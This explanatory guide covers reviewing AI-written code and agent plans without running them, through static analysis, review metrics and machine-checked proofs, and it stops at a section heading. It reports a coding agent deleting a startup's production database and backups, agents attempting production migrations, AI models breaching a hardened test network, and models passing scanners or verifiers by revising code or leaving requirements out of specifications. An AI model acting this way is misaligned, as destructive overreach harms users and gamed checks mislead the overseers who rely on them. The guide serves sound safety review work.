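# Reviewing AI-written code and agent plans that cannot safely be run

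## When code and plans have to be judged without running them

Static review means judging a program or a plan of action by reading and analysing it, without running it. For most software, running it and checking the result is still the better test. Static review matters when running could do lasting harm, when it is impossible, or when the program would run normally without revealing its fault. AI systems now write code and operate computers, and somebody still has to approve or refuse what they propose.

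### Changes, agents, plans and actions

Programmers spend much of their time editing existing programs. A proposed edit is called a change, and the reviewer usually sees it as a diff, which lists the lines the edit adds and removes. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the author edits a branch, which is a separate line of the code's history, and then opens a pull request to merge it into another branch, usually the main one. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a pull request puts the description, the diff, the discussion and the results of automated checks in one place. Colleagues comment on individual lines, and the merge follows once the required reviews and checks are complete. Tests and some builds run the proposed code, so a reviewer who means to read it before anything runs has to find out when those checks start.

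An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model that works in a control loop, exploring and editing files, running commands and reading the output. An action is one step that the agent asks to take, such as a shell command or a database query. A plan is the list of steps it proposes before it starts work.

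Suppose the owner of a web shop asks an agent to remove a customer field that nobody uses any more. The plan might be to search the code for the field, delete every use of it, write a script that drops the column from the database, and run the script. The code edits are a change, and the command that runs the script is an action. A reviewer can object to the plan, the diff or the command, but objecting doesn't help much after the command has run.

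### Where running is ruled out

The script in that example is a database migration, which changes a database's structure. *Active Record Migrations*, the guide to migrations in the web framework Ruby on Rails, explains that the framework can reverse many of them automatically. If a migration created a table, for example, reversing it removes the table. The guide calls others "just plain irreversible" because they destroy data. The shop can put the dropped column back, but the column will be empty. A migration can also fail halfway. Some databases can treat a structural change as all-or-nothing, but on the rest, the parts that succeeded stay in place and someone has to undo them by hand. So a trial run on the production database, the live one that customers use, has the same effects as a real migration. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the safeguards on the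 company's coding agent, mentions an incident log that includes agents' attempts to run migrations on production databases.

Faulty code in machinery and medical devices can injure people. An infusion pump, for example, delivers a drug into a patient's vein, and its software converts the prescribed dose into motor speed. When the manufacturer changes that conversion routine, it can and should test the new version on a bench, with a jar in place of the patient. But the bench tests may miss a body weight at which the conversion is wrong, and that error should be found before the pump is used on a patient.

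A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money by its own rules on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The Ethereum project's guide *Smart contract security* warns that developers usually cannot patch a contract after deployment and that owners mostly cannot recover stolen assets. To make later changes possible, developers can have users call a small fixed contract that forwards each call to a second contract, then point the first at a replacement when the code needs to change. The guide adds that such upgrades may take time because they often need several parties' approval.

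The lending service Moonwell ran into that delay in February 2026, after a pull request co-authored by Claude Opus 4.6 set up a price feed for a token called cbETH. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that the feed used only the exchange rate between cbETH and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and left out ether's price in dollars. The feed therefore priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Borrowers lost their collateral, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt. Monitoring caught the discrepancy and Moonwell capped new borrowing, but any correction could not take effect until after a five-day vote and delay period, and liquidations continued in the meantime.

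It is debatable how much the model is to blame. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first attributed the fault to Claude later conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake. Running the code in tests could have helped. According to Protos, Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy said that an automated test suite catches errors of this kind, and that this project had no test for whether a price was sane. A reviewer could also have caught the error by checking the units in the diff. Once the code was deployed, Moonwell could not correct it quickly.

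Code may also be hostile, and running it to check it could carry out the attack. Suppose an agent finds a small library on a stranger's page and asks to run its setup script. The script would run with the developer's permissions and could reach the developer's files and keys. The damage may be done before any output appears. For this reason, the default rules of Anthropic's auto mode block code cloned from outside repositories, though they let an agent install packages that the project already lists as requirements.

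In the remaining case, running the code does no harm but reveals nothing. For example, a controller might use a 32-bit number to count the milliseconds since it was switched on. That number has 2^32 values, about 4.29 billion, so the count returns to zero after 49.7 days, and any line that compares an earlier time with a later one may then go wrong. A month-long test would pass, but someone who reads the counter's declaration can spot the problem in a minute.

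### How few inputs a test covers

A test runs a program on inputs that somebody chose and compares the result with the one expected. The chosen inputs are nearly always a vanishing share of the possible ones. Consider a function that takes two 64-bit numbers. Each number has 2^64 possible values, so the number of input pairs is

2^64 × 2^64 = 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38.

A billion computers, each trying a billion pairs a second, would need about eleven trillion years to get through them.

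Testers don't always need to try every input, because programs treat most inputs alike. A handful of tests can work well if they include one input from each group that the code handles differently, but those groups can be hard to identify. Suppose a function averages two 64-bit numbers by adding them and halving the sum. Tests with 4 and 10, or with 200 and 300, pass. If both numbers are close to the 64-bit maximum, the sum no longer fits, and in many programming languages it wraps round to a much smaller number, so the result is lower than both inputs. Half of all possible pairs overflow, yet a tester who thinks in everyday numbers will never try one of them. *Smart contract security* notes that unit tests, which are small tests of single functions, are only as good as people make them and tend to miss edge cases. Someone who reads the addition in the code considers every pair at once, although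 Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, limits how far any program can do the same.

Another weakness of an author's own tests is that they tend to reflect the author's misunderstanding. Lin and colleagues had agents try to repair 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, 81% to 100% of the repairs that failed the official tests had passed the agents' own checks. An agent's report that its tests pass therefore gives a reviewer only weak evidence that the change is correct.

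The same experiment measured how much running code had helped. In one condition, the researchers told the agents not to run the projects' tests and left the dependencies uninstalled, a setting they compare to "read-only analysis". The commercial agents solved on average only 1.25 percentage points fewer bugs than when they could run code without limits, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Code still ran tests occasionally despite the instruction, so the researchers repeated one part of the experiment with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then solved 63 of 100 bugs, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely.

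That is encouraging for anyone who has to work by reading, but the evidence is limited. The agents were repairing bugs rather than judging someone else's repairs. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest. And the researchers still ran the official tests to decide which repairs were right.

### Why a sandbox is not always an answer

Much ordinary code is best run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the code's effects. A sandbox typically has its own files and little or no network access.

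A sandbox lacks the real data and the real services. Lin and colleagues note that a proper run needs the right dependencies, databases and outside services, and somebody has to set all of that up for each project. A migration that fails on a malformed record from the web shop's first year will still succeed on a copy of the database with fifty invented customers. Connecting the sandbox to more of the real world makes it more faithful but weakens its isolation. Anthropic says of its own product that anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation.

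In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single call to the hosting company's interface. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The error should have stayed in staging, a separate rehearsal copy of the system. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, puts more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. The agent's access tokens carried broad permissions that also worked outside staging, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the interface required no confirmation.

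The other weakness is that the sandbox has to contain code that may try to escape. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes it hard to assume that a sandbox will hold. It reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, although the testers had planted no way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Breaking into a network is also a different task from breaking out of a sandbox, though both depend on finding a flaw in a barrier. The Institute changed the security of its test environments that autumn and described work still to be done.

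### Measuring how good a review is

When code or a plan is judged by reading it instead of running it, anyone who relies on that judgment needs to know how often it is wrong. It can be wrong in two ways, and a single score hides one of them. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer, human or machine, checks 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a real fault.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
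| Faulty changes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound changes | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the review catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of real faults that it misses, 10 out of 50, or 20%. It always equals one minus recall. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real faults, 40 out of 135, or about 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the review flags, 95 out of 950, or 10%.

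Precision and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 95 false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that are wrongly flagged, while precision is the share of warnings that are correct. In this table, seven of every ten warnings are wrong even though the false alarm rate is only 10%, because sound changes are so much more common than faulty ones. If only 5 of the 1,000 changes were faulty and the reviewer were just as good, it would catch 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 4%. Precision on one project is therefore a poor guide to precision on another where faults are rarer.

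The person who approves changes probably cares most about what share of changes are still faulty after a clean review, meaning one that found no fault. None of the four supplies this number directly. Of the 865 changes with a clean review, 10 are faulty, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% before the review. Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on how much harm a fault could do. It may be fine for a web page but is surely not for the infusion pump.

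Overall accuracy isn't a useful measure here, because a reviewer who approved every change without reading it would be right about 950 in 1,000 but have a miss rate of 100%.

Recall is also the hardest of these to measure outside an experiment. A team can calculate precision by checking each warning, but it can't count the faults it missed until they cause trouble. Researchers avoid this problem by using collections in which they already know the faults. Anthropic measured its false-negative rate (misses) on collections of dangerous actions and its false-positive rate (false alarms) on a separate sample of 10,000 ordinary ones. Calculating precision from these rates also requires knowing how common dangerous actions are in daily use.

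### Choosing how much to run

Before reading a change, the reviewer has to decide whether to run it, and how fully. A full run reveals the most and suits work whose worst outcome can be reversed at once, such as a new layout for an internal report. Running the change in a sandbox suits code that needs little from outside, provided the sandbox is strong enough for code the reviewer distrusts that much. Some tools offer a dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it. Reading alone is for whatever can't be tested safely or usefully in any of these ways.

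Most real cases combine these approaches. For the web shop's migration, a careful reviewer would read the script, rehearse it on a copy restored from a recent backup, and then check that the rehearsed script is the one going to production. The reviewer can sometimes also change the options, for example by having the shop make a fresh backup on separate storage and practise restoring it. Dropping the wrong column would then cause an outage and lose any orders placed since the backup. Without those precautions, the data is protected only by the reviewer's reading of the script.

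## Running static analysis tools and reading their results

When reading is the only safeguard, a static analysis tool can do part of the reading. It usually finishes within minutes or hours and applies the same fixed rules to every line. Reviewers still have to interpret its report, because tools differ in what they can detect, and the widely used ones missed most of the real faults in some recent tests.

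### From type checking to taint tracking

The simplest of these tools, the type checker, is built into many programming languages. It assigns each value a type, such as number or text, and checks whether every operation receives a type it accepts. If a function expects a number and some line passes it a customer's name, the checker rejects that line before the program runs. Programmers can also define narrower types. If the infusion pump's code gave milligrams and micrograms separate types, the checker would reject a line that used one in place of the other, but it would still accept a wrong number of milligrams.

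Pattern-matching tools search for code patterns known to be bad. Semgrep, a widely used example, parses source code into a tree that represents its structure and compares parts of the tree with a set of rules. One rule matches the C function strcat, which joins two pieces of text without checking that the result fits in memory. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) explains that Semgrep doesn't need to build the project first. This matters when the code may be hostile, because some other static analysis tools observe a build, which can run the project's own scripts.

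A pattern can match a dangerous call, but the danger often depends on where the data came from. If the program pastes text from the web shop's search box into a database command, a visitor can add commands of their own. Taint tracking looks for this kind of flaw. The tool marks the search box as a source of untrusted data and the database call as a sink, a place where such data could do harm. It then follows the data through assignments and function calls, and warns if the data can reach the sink without passing through a function that makes it safe.

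GitHub's CodeQL is a common static analysis tool. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), it converts source code into a database that includes how data flows through the program, and queries search that database for particular weaknesses.

Taint tracking has to simplify how data moves through a program. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that stores a harmless fixed string under one key of a lookup table and a user's input under another, then retrieves the harmless string and puts it into a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both warn of an attack, because they register untrusted data going into the table and some data coming out, without matching the keys. Taint tracking is also of little use for some kinds of fault. *ARQ* (2026) points out that it doesn't capture how long a piece of memory remains valid or whether two pointers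 lead to the same place, information needed to detect most types of vulnerability in C and C++.

### Working with ranges of values

Abstract interpretation can prove that certain errors never happen. Instead of running a program on particular values, the tool works through it with a description of all the values each variable might hold. The simplest description is an interval, a lowest and a highest value. Here is a short C example:

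```
int a[10];
int i = read_input();
if (i < 0 || i > 9) return;
a[i] = 1;
int j = 9 - i;
a[i + j] = 1;
```

The array has ten elements, indexed 0 to 9. After the second line, i could be any 32-bit integer, so its interval is [−2^31, 2^31 − 1]. The third line exits the function if i is below 0 or above 9, so i is in [0, 9] on any path that continues. Those are all valid indices, so the first write to the array is safe for every possible input.

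The tool then calculates j. Its lowest value is 9 − 9 = 0 and its highest is 9 − 0 = 9, which gives [0, 9] again. To get the interval for i + j, the tool adds the two lowest values and the two highest:

[0 + 0, 9 + 9] = [0, 18]

Places 10 to 18 don't exist, so the tool warns that the last line may write outside the array. This is a false alarm, because i + j is always 9. The intervals record the range of each variable but not the relation between them. Some analyses also record such relations, but they take more time and memory.

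Loops need one more step. If a counter starts at 0 and rises by one on each pass, its interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2], and the tool could keep extending it for a very long time. So the tool jumps to a deliberately wide interval, such as zero to infinity, and then narrows it using the loop's condition. If the condition is "counter below 10", the interval inside the loop is [0, 9].

This arithmetic can expose faults in code that looks safe when read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one in an Android sound driver. The code rejects any value above 16, then uses the value as the limit of a loop that writes into a 16-element array. The value is a signed 64-bit number, but the loop limit has only 32 bits. The number −(2^32 − 17) passes the check and becomes 17 when cut to 32 bits, so the loop writes one element past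 the end of the array. Human reviewers and an AI filter had overlooked this fault. Frama-C/Eva, an abstract interpretation tool for C, can track the full range of values through the check and the conversion.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No static analysis tool can check the behaviour of every program without ever missing a problem or raising a false alarm. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that, for any non-trivial property of what programs do, no algorithm can take every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

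The proof shows that a perfect tool would also solve the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will finish, and then does the opposite.

No tool can always answer correctly whether a program can delete the shop's orders table. For any program M and input x, we could write a program N that simulates M on x without touching anything outside the simulation, discards the result, and then deletes the table. N deletes the table exactly when M halts on x, so a tool that was always right about programs like N could be used to determine whether any M halts on any x, which no program can do.

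The same construction works for other properties. A program that runs forever and does nothing either has the property or lacks it. If it has the property, N's final step should behave like a program that lacks it, and vice versa.

The theorem rules out only a tool that always answers, is always right, and handles every program. A tool can still be right about many programs and answer "don't know" about the rest, or make all its mistakes in one direction, as interval analysis does. It can also accept only restricted programs, such as those whose loops run a fixed number of times. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "DROP". It also doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and a tool could in principle check every state. But even one megabyte of memory has 2^8,388,608 possible states, which is far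 too many to check in practice.

### Soundness, completeness and "soundiness"

A static analysis tool is sound for a kind of error if it never misses one, which means its miss rate is zero. It is complete if every warning it raises is a real error, which means its precision is 100%. Interval analysis is sound but not complete, as the false alarm about i + j showed. By Rice's theorem, no tool that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete for every program.

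Vendors and researchers don't always use these words in the same way. The aviation standard DO-333 uses "sound" in the static analysis sense, in which a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true" (quoted in Chapman, *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*). Smaragdakis (2016) notes that people who analyse running programs typically call a tool sound if it warns only of true bugs, which is nearly the reverse.

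Most practical tools give up full soundness on purpose. In *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't. Certain language features make full soundness impractical. JavaScript's eval, for example, runs any text as code, and that text may not exist until the program is running. A sound tool would have to assume that eval could do anything, so nearly every later line would look dangerous and the analysis might become too large to finish. Practical tools therefore often treat eval as if it did nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance.

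Livshits and colleagues call a tool "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly and makes specific, well-understood exceptions. They defend the compromise because a bug finder can be useful without finding everything, but they want tool makers to state the exceptions clearly. The exceptions aren't rare, as few large JavaScript programs avoid eval altogether. In Java, reflection lets a program choose which code to call while it runs, and an analysis that ignores it can miss much of the program.

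### How many real faults the tools catch

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four conventional tools and several AI-based ones on 265 known vulnerabilities in real C, C++ and Java projects. They also ran the tools on 24 current projects to see how they behave in ordinary use, and judged a sample of the warnings. The table gives recall on the known vulnerabilities and the share of sampled warnings that were wrong (one minus precision). SpotBugs analyzes Java, and the Clang Static Analyzer analyzes C and C++.

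| Tool | Recall, C/C++ | Recall, Java | Wrong warnings, C/C++ | Wrong warnings, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 14% | 14% | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 7% | 100% | 93% |
| SpotBugs | – | 15% | – | 86% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0% | – | 86% | – |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 60% | 64% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 59% | 82% | 74% | 82% |

The two coding agents found far more flaws than the conventional tools, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage somewhat. The known flaws were public, so the models' training data may have included them. Codex also labelled the warnings as right or wrong, including its own, although people who rechecked 621 of the labels agreed with 94% of them. Codex's low rates of wrong warnings are based on only 22 warnings in each column. These problems are less likely to explain the conventional tools' low recall.

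Static analysis tools miss many bugs because they lack information about each project. To find a memory leak, a tool has to recognise the functions that reserve and release memory, and large projects often write their own. CodeQL at first found 3 of the 50 memory leaks. Given a list of each project's own memory functions, it found 28. It missed the other 22 largely because its queries focus on memory held in a function's local variables.

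Project conventions also cause false alarms. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about one multimedia project, gpac, and 4,827 of them were for code that didn't check the results of certain functions for null. By the project's conventions, those functions never return null.

Older measurements also found low recall. Habib and Pradel reported in 2018 that three Java bug finders together caught 27 of 594 known bugs, and Lipp and colleagues found in 2022 that C analysers missed between 47% and 80% of known vulnerabilities. Recall looks much better on artificial tests. Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java test programs with planted flaws and harmless look-alikes. CodeQL found 97% of the planted flaws but also flagged 68% of the harmless programs. A vendor's figure from a benchmark like this is a poor guide to recall on a real project.

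The most useful measurement for AI-written code comes from Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*. Their reviewers examined 1,080 GPT-4o samples, each written for a task likely to produce a particular weakness, and found that weakness in 39% of them. CodeQL caught 34% of these weak samples, and 67% of its findings were right. Semgrep caught 54%, but only 52% of its findings were right. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

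*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a much worse result, with six tools together missing 88 of 90 flaws in AI-written code. Most of the flaws involved a multiplication that overflows when a program calculates how much memory to reserve. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose analyser selected the 90 flaws, so the figure can't be taken as the tools' recall on flaws in general. Their overflow check also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but on a 64-bit system, multiplying a 32-bit count by a small item size normally doesn't overflow. The result still shows that the tools' usual rules barely cover this kind of arithmetic.

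### Combining tools with models

Since missing knowledge about a project lowers recall so much, one approach is to have a model supply it. A system called IRIS asks a model to label the functions in a Java project that act as sources or sinks. It inserts the labels into ready-made CodeQL queries, runs the queries, and has the model recheck the results. According to *Less Is More* (2026), IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 vulnerabilities in a benchmark on which CodeQL alone found 27.

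Li, Jiang and colleagues found a similar advantage on 105 Java flaws. CodeQL alone caught 17, while IRIS caught 43 with GPT-4 but only 33 with the newer GPT-5.4, which also produced far fewer warnings. When IRIS's warnings on current projects were sampled, 98% were wrong with GPT-4 and 79% with GPT-5.4. Some of the wrong warnings came from bad labels, such as treating the ordinary Java operation that stores an item in a table as a dangerous sink.

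A model can also write whole queries. *QLCoder* (2025) reports success on 31 of 48 path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. It failed on all four flaws filed under access control or missing authorisation. The sample is tiny, but such flaws depend on who should be allowed to do what, which is hard to express as a flow of data.

In the other common arrangement, the tool raises warnings and a model sorts them. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at Tencent, found that the best techniques removed 94% to 98% of false alarms. But the model can also discard a true warning, and then nobody looks at the fault again.

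Xiong and Zhang measured both effects on the OWASP Benchmark. Of the harmless programs, 98.3% were flagged by at least one of four tools, and 6.3% remained flagged after an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 had sorted the warnings. The agent also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it judged, or 22%. It dismissed about 1% of the flaws that let users inject database commands, but 85% of those involving weak hashing, which it often treated as a matter of good practice rather than a real flaw. A team that uses such a filter should therefore measure how many real flaws of each type the filter dismisses.

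Dismissing a static analysis warning requires showing that no possible run of the program triggers the bug, while a single run that does is enough to confirm it. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that a model's explanation can't show that no such run exists, and their experiment supports them. They used 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. Codex, running GPT-5.5, dismissed 18 of the 40, and it still dismissed 11 when told to prioritize keeping real bugs.

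The paper's own system, Evident, instead has the model write a small C program that sets up the code around the warning. Frama-C/Eva then determines whether the error can occur there. Automatic checks reject setups that narrow the inputs, for example by assuming that a value an attacker controls lies between 0 and 16. With GPT-5.5, Evident dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the real bugs. Its overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 73% for Codex, because it kept more false alarms.

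The checks don't prove that the small program preserves every dangerous run of the original. The test also covered only 40 bugs, and a filter that wrongly dismissed 7% of real bugs would still keep all 40 about one time in eighteen. Even so, letting a sound analysis decide what to dismiss seems much safer than letting the model decide. Models may also accept wrong tool output, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that tests of these combined systems usually measure only the final result.

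### Reading a report with no warnings

About 420 of Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 samples (39%) contained the weakness in question. CodeQL caught roughly 143 of these, so about 278 of the 864 samples it passed (32%) were still faulty. About 30% of the samples Semgrep passed were faulty. Either tool is worth running because the faults it catches take little effort to find, but a clean report should barely change the decision to approve.

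The reviewer should also check that the tool analysed the code, because someone who looks only at the list of warnings could mistake a failed scan for a clean one. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) used CodeQL to scan 7,696 GitHub files whose comments credited an AI tool, and 53.6% of the files produced no findings. But CodeQL's diagnostics marked 41 of the 69 TypeScript files credited to GitHub Copilot as erroneous.

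The reviewer should next check which rules the tool applies. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that only two of the 290 rules in PMD, a popular Java checker, were about security. A clean PMD report is therefore almost no evidence that the code is safe from attackers. It also helps to know whether the rules cover the project's own functions, whether the code uses features that the tool ignores, and whether somebody has switched off warnings in the code under review. If a model sorted the warnings, the reviewer should ask for the ones it discarded.

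A clean report means even less if an AI author has revised the code until the warnings stopped. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had Claude models repair Python code they had written, and counted a repair as a pass when the scanners CodeQL and Bandit found nothing. When the models received the scanners' warnings, the number of findings fell by 57% on average, but 18% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding. Because the same scanners supplied the warnings and scored the repairs, the experiment couldn't measure how many undetected faults remained.

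A clean report from a sound tool is much stronger evidence, but only about the errors the tool checks for and under the assumptions it makes. Eva can show that a program never writes outside an array, but it cannot detect a wrong dose in the infusion pump's code if the number fits in its variable. Similarly, a scanner for the web shop's migration would pass a script that drops the wrong column. To detect these faults, a tool needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and a proof can then check the code against it.

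## Asking for a machine-checked proof

A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do. If code comes with a proof that it meets its specification, a small checking program can confirm the proof without running the code. The proof covers every input the specification allows, which tests can rarely do. But it can't show that the specification is right, and in 2026 the proof checkers themselves turned out to have faults.

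### Specifying a sort

Suppose the web shop's agent has written a function that sorts a list of prices from lowest to highest. An obvious specification is that the output must be in order:

out[i] ≤ out[i+1] for every position i that has a right-hand neighbour

A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no neighbours to compare. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules that out, but a function that returns a row of zeros still passes. Suppose we also require the two lists to contain the same prices. The function could still turn 5, 5, 9 into 5, 9, 9. What's missing is that each price must appear equally often in both lists:

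count(v, out) = count(v, in) for every value v

Together with the ordering rule, this leaves exactly one correct output for each input. If the function sorted whole orders by price instead of just prices, two orders with the same price could appear in either sequence, and the specification would need another line if the shop cared which came first.

Most specifications have a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the required outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) shows how each can go wrong, using a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. A precondition that requires every number to be larger than the one before is too strict. It excludes lists with repeated numbers, so the proof doesn't cover those lists and the program may do anything with them. A postcondition that accepts any position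 holding the number is too weak, because a program that returns the position of the third copy would pass.

Safety requirements are easy to get wrong in the same way. For example, the infusion pump would satisfy "never deliver more than the maximum dose" even if it delivered nothing.

### How a proof covers every input

Insertion sort is a simple way to write the shop's function. It works through the list from left to right and swaps each new element leftwards until the neighbour on its left is no larger. To prove that it works, we need an invariant, which is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after each pass. Here the invariant is that the first k elements are in order and the whole list contains each value as often as the input did.

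1. At the start, k is 0. There is nothing to be out of order, and no element has moved.
2. Suppose the invariant holds for some k. The next element moves left past every larger one and stops, so the first k + 1 elements are now in order. Swapping never adds or removes a value, so the counts are unchanged.
3. When k reaches the length of the list, the invariant is the same as the specification.

The proof also has to show that the function finishes. Otherwise, a function that runs forever would count as correct because it never returns a wrong list. Here each element can move left at most k places, so every pass ends.

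These few steps cover lists of any length. Verification tools turn such steps into logical formulas. Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, and Verus, a tool for programs written in Rust, hand the formulas to an automatic solver, and the author helps by writing invariants. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, the author instead builds a complete proof, usually with some automation, and a component called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for people to audit completely.

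Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is routine, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. A wrong step fails the check whoever wrote it, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the author. George Necula applied this idea in 1997 in a scheme called proof-carrying code. The computer that receives a program sets a safety policy, for example that the program may use only its own memory. The sender supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver works out from the program itself which formula needs proving, then checks that the proof establishes it. If somebody alters the program on the way, the formula may change too. The receiver refuses the altered program unless the proof still fits, in which case the program still obeys the policy.

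Rice's theorem does not prevent reviewers from asking for a machine-checked proof, because the author has to find the proof and the checker can reject any program that comes without one.

### What models can specify and prove

Proofs of this kind used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted them. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could write them instead. They gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with a proof, usually allowing five attempts with the checker's error messages in between. In September 2025, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny's solver does much of the proving automatically, which probably explains part of the difference. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code, the success rate had risen from 68% to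 96% in a year.

Somebody also has to write the specification. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested models separately on writing specifications, code and proofs, using 1,006 problems from programming competitions. GPT-5.5, which did best overall, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. Given correct code and a correct specification, it wrote an acceptable proof for 13.8%. It produced all three together for 6.8%.

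That last figure understates what an agent could do, because the models had a single attempt and no error messages. GPT-5.5 proved 14.5% of a sample of 200 problems after one round of repair and 48.5% after ten. Agarwal and colleagues let their agents use the verifier while writing specifications for 581 competition problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of them, and the other leading models for 51% to 58%.

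The most relevant experiment for reviewers of AI-written code is in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Each model received a requirement in ordinary English, wrote its own specification, and then wrote code to meet that specification. The researchers checked whether the code passed the verifier and, separately, whether the specification covered every requirement on a hidden list. On average, 71.0% of the programs passed the verifier, but only 44.1% passed with a complete specification. So nearly four in ten of the verified programs were checked against a specification that left out part of what the user had asked for.

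Claude Sonnet 5 did best. These are its results on 100 problems in each language, before any repairs:

| Language | Verified | Verified with a complete specification |
|---|---|---|
| C | 73 | 30 |
| Java | 90 | 65 |
| Rust | 96 | 68 |
| Python | 79 | 76 |

In C, more than half of the verified programs had an incomplete specification. A C specification also has to state which memory the function may use and what it must leave unchanged, so the writer has more to forget. The scoring may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an automatic procedure compared the specifications with the list and gave no credit for anything it couldn't interpret.

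The experiment also shows that a model writing its own specification can pass the verifier more easily if it leaves requirements out. When Qian and colleagues had the models list the requirements before formalising them, the specifications became more complete, but the share of programs that passed fell from 71.0% to 65.6%. Repairing code until it passes does little to fix omissions. Repairs raised DeepSeek V3.2's number of verified C programs from 34 to 60, but the number with a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

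Stronger models have come out since these studies, so the reported success rates are probably lower than current models would achieve. A better model may also write more complete specifications, but the reviewer can't use the proof checker to confirm this.

### Testing the specification instead of the program

It is hard to find every gap in a specification, even by reading it carefully. Human experts reviewed each problem in VeriContest for completeness, but when Xie and colleagues then tested the problems automatically, they found 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6% of the total. One was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list and returns −1 for each if the number is absent. The specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

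The researchers found such gaps by turning specifications into small programs that accept or reject a given answer, then giving them wrong answers. This is useful when the real program is too dangerous to run, because only the specification runs. A reviewer can do the same by hand on a few cases. For the sorting function, the input 5, 5, 9 with the wrong output 5, 9, 9 shows that a specification is too weak if it checks which prices appear but not how many times each appears.

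Wrong answers test a specification best when they come from someone trying to break it. Agarwal and colleagues included inputs that human competitors had devised to defeat each other's programs, and these exposed errors that the competitions' official tests had missed. Asking a model to judge the specification was less reliable, because the model missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

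A proof may also save the experts little work. In VeriContest, the median program has 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof. The reviewer can leave the proof to the checker, but reading the specification is nearly as much work as reading the code. The saving is larger when a short specification governs a long program. For such cases, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, using it as the specification, and having the AI prove that a faster version always gives the same result.

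### The compression library lean-zip

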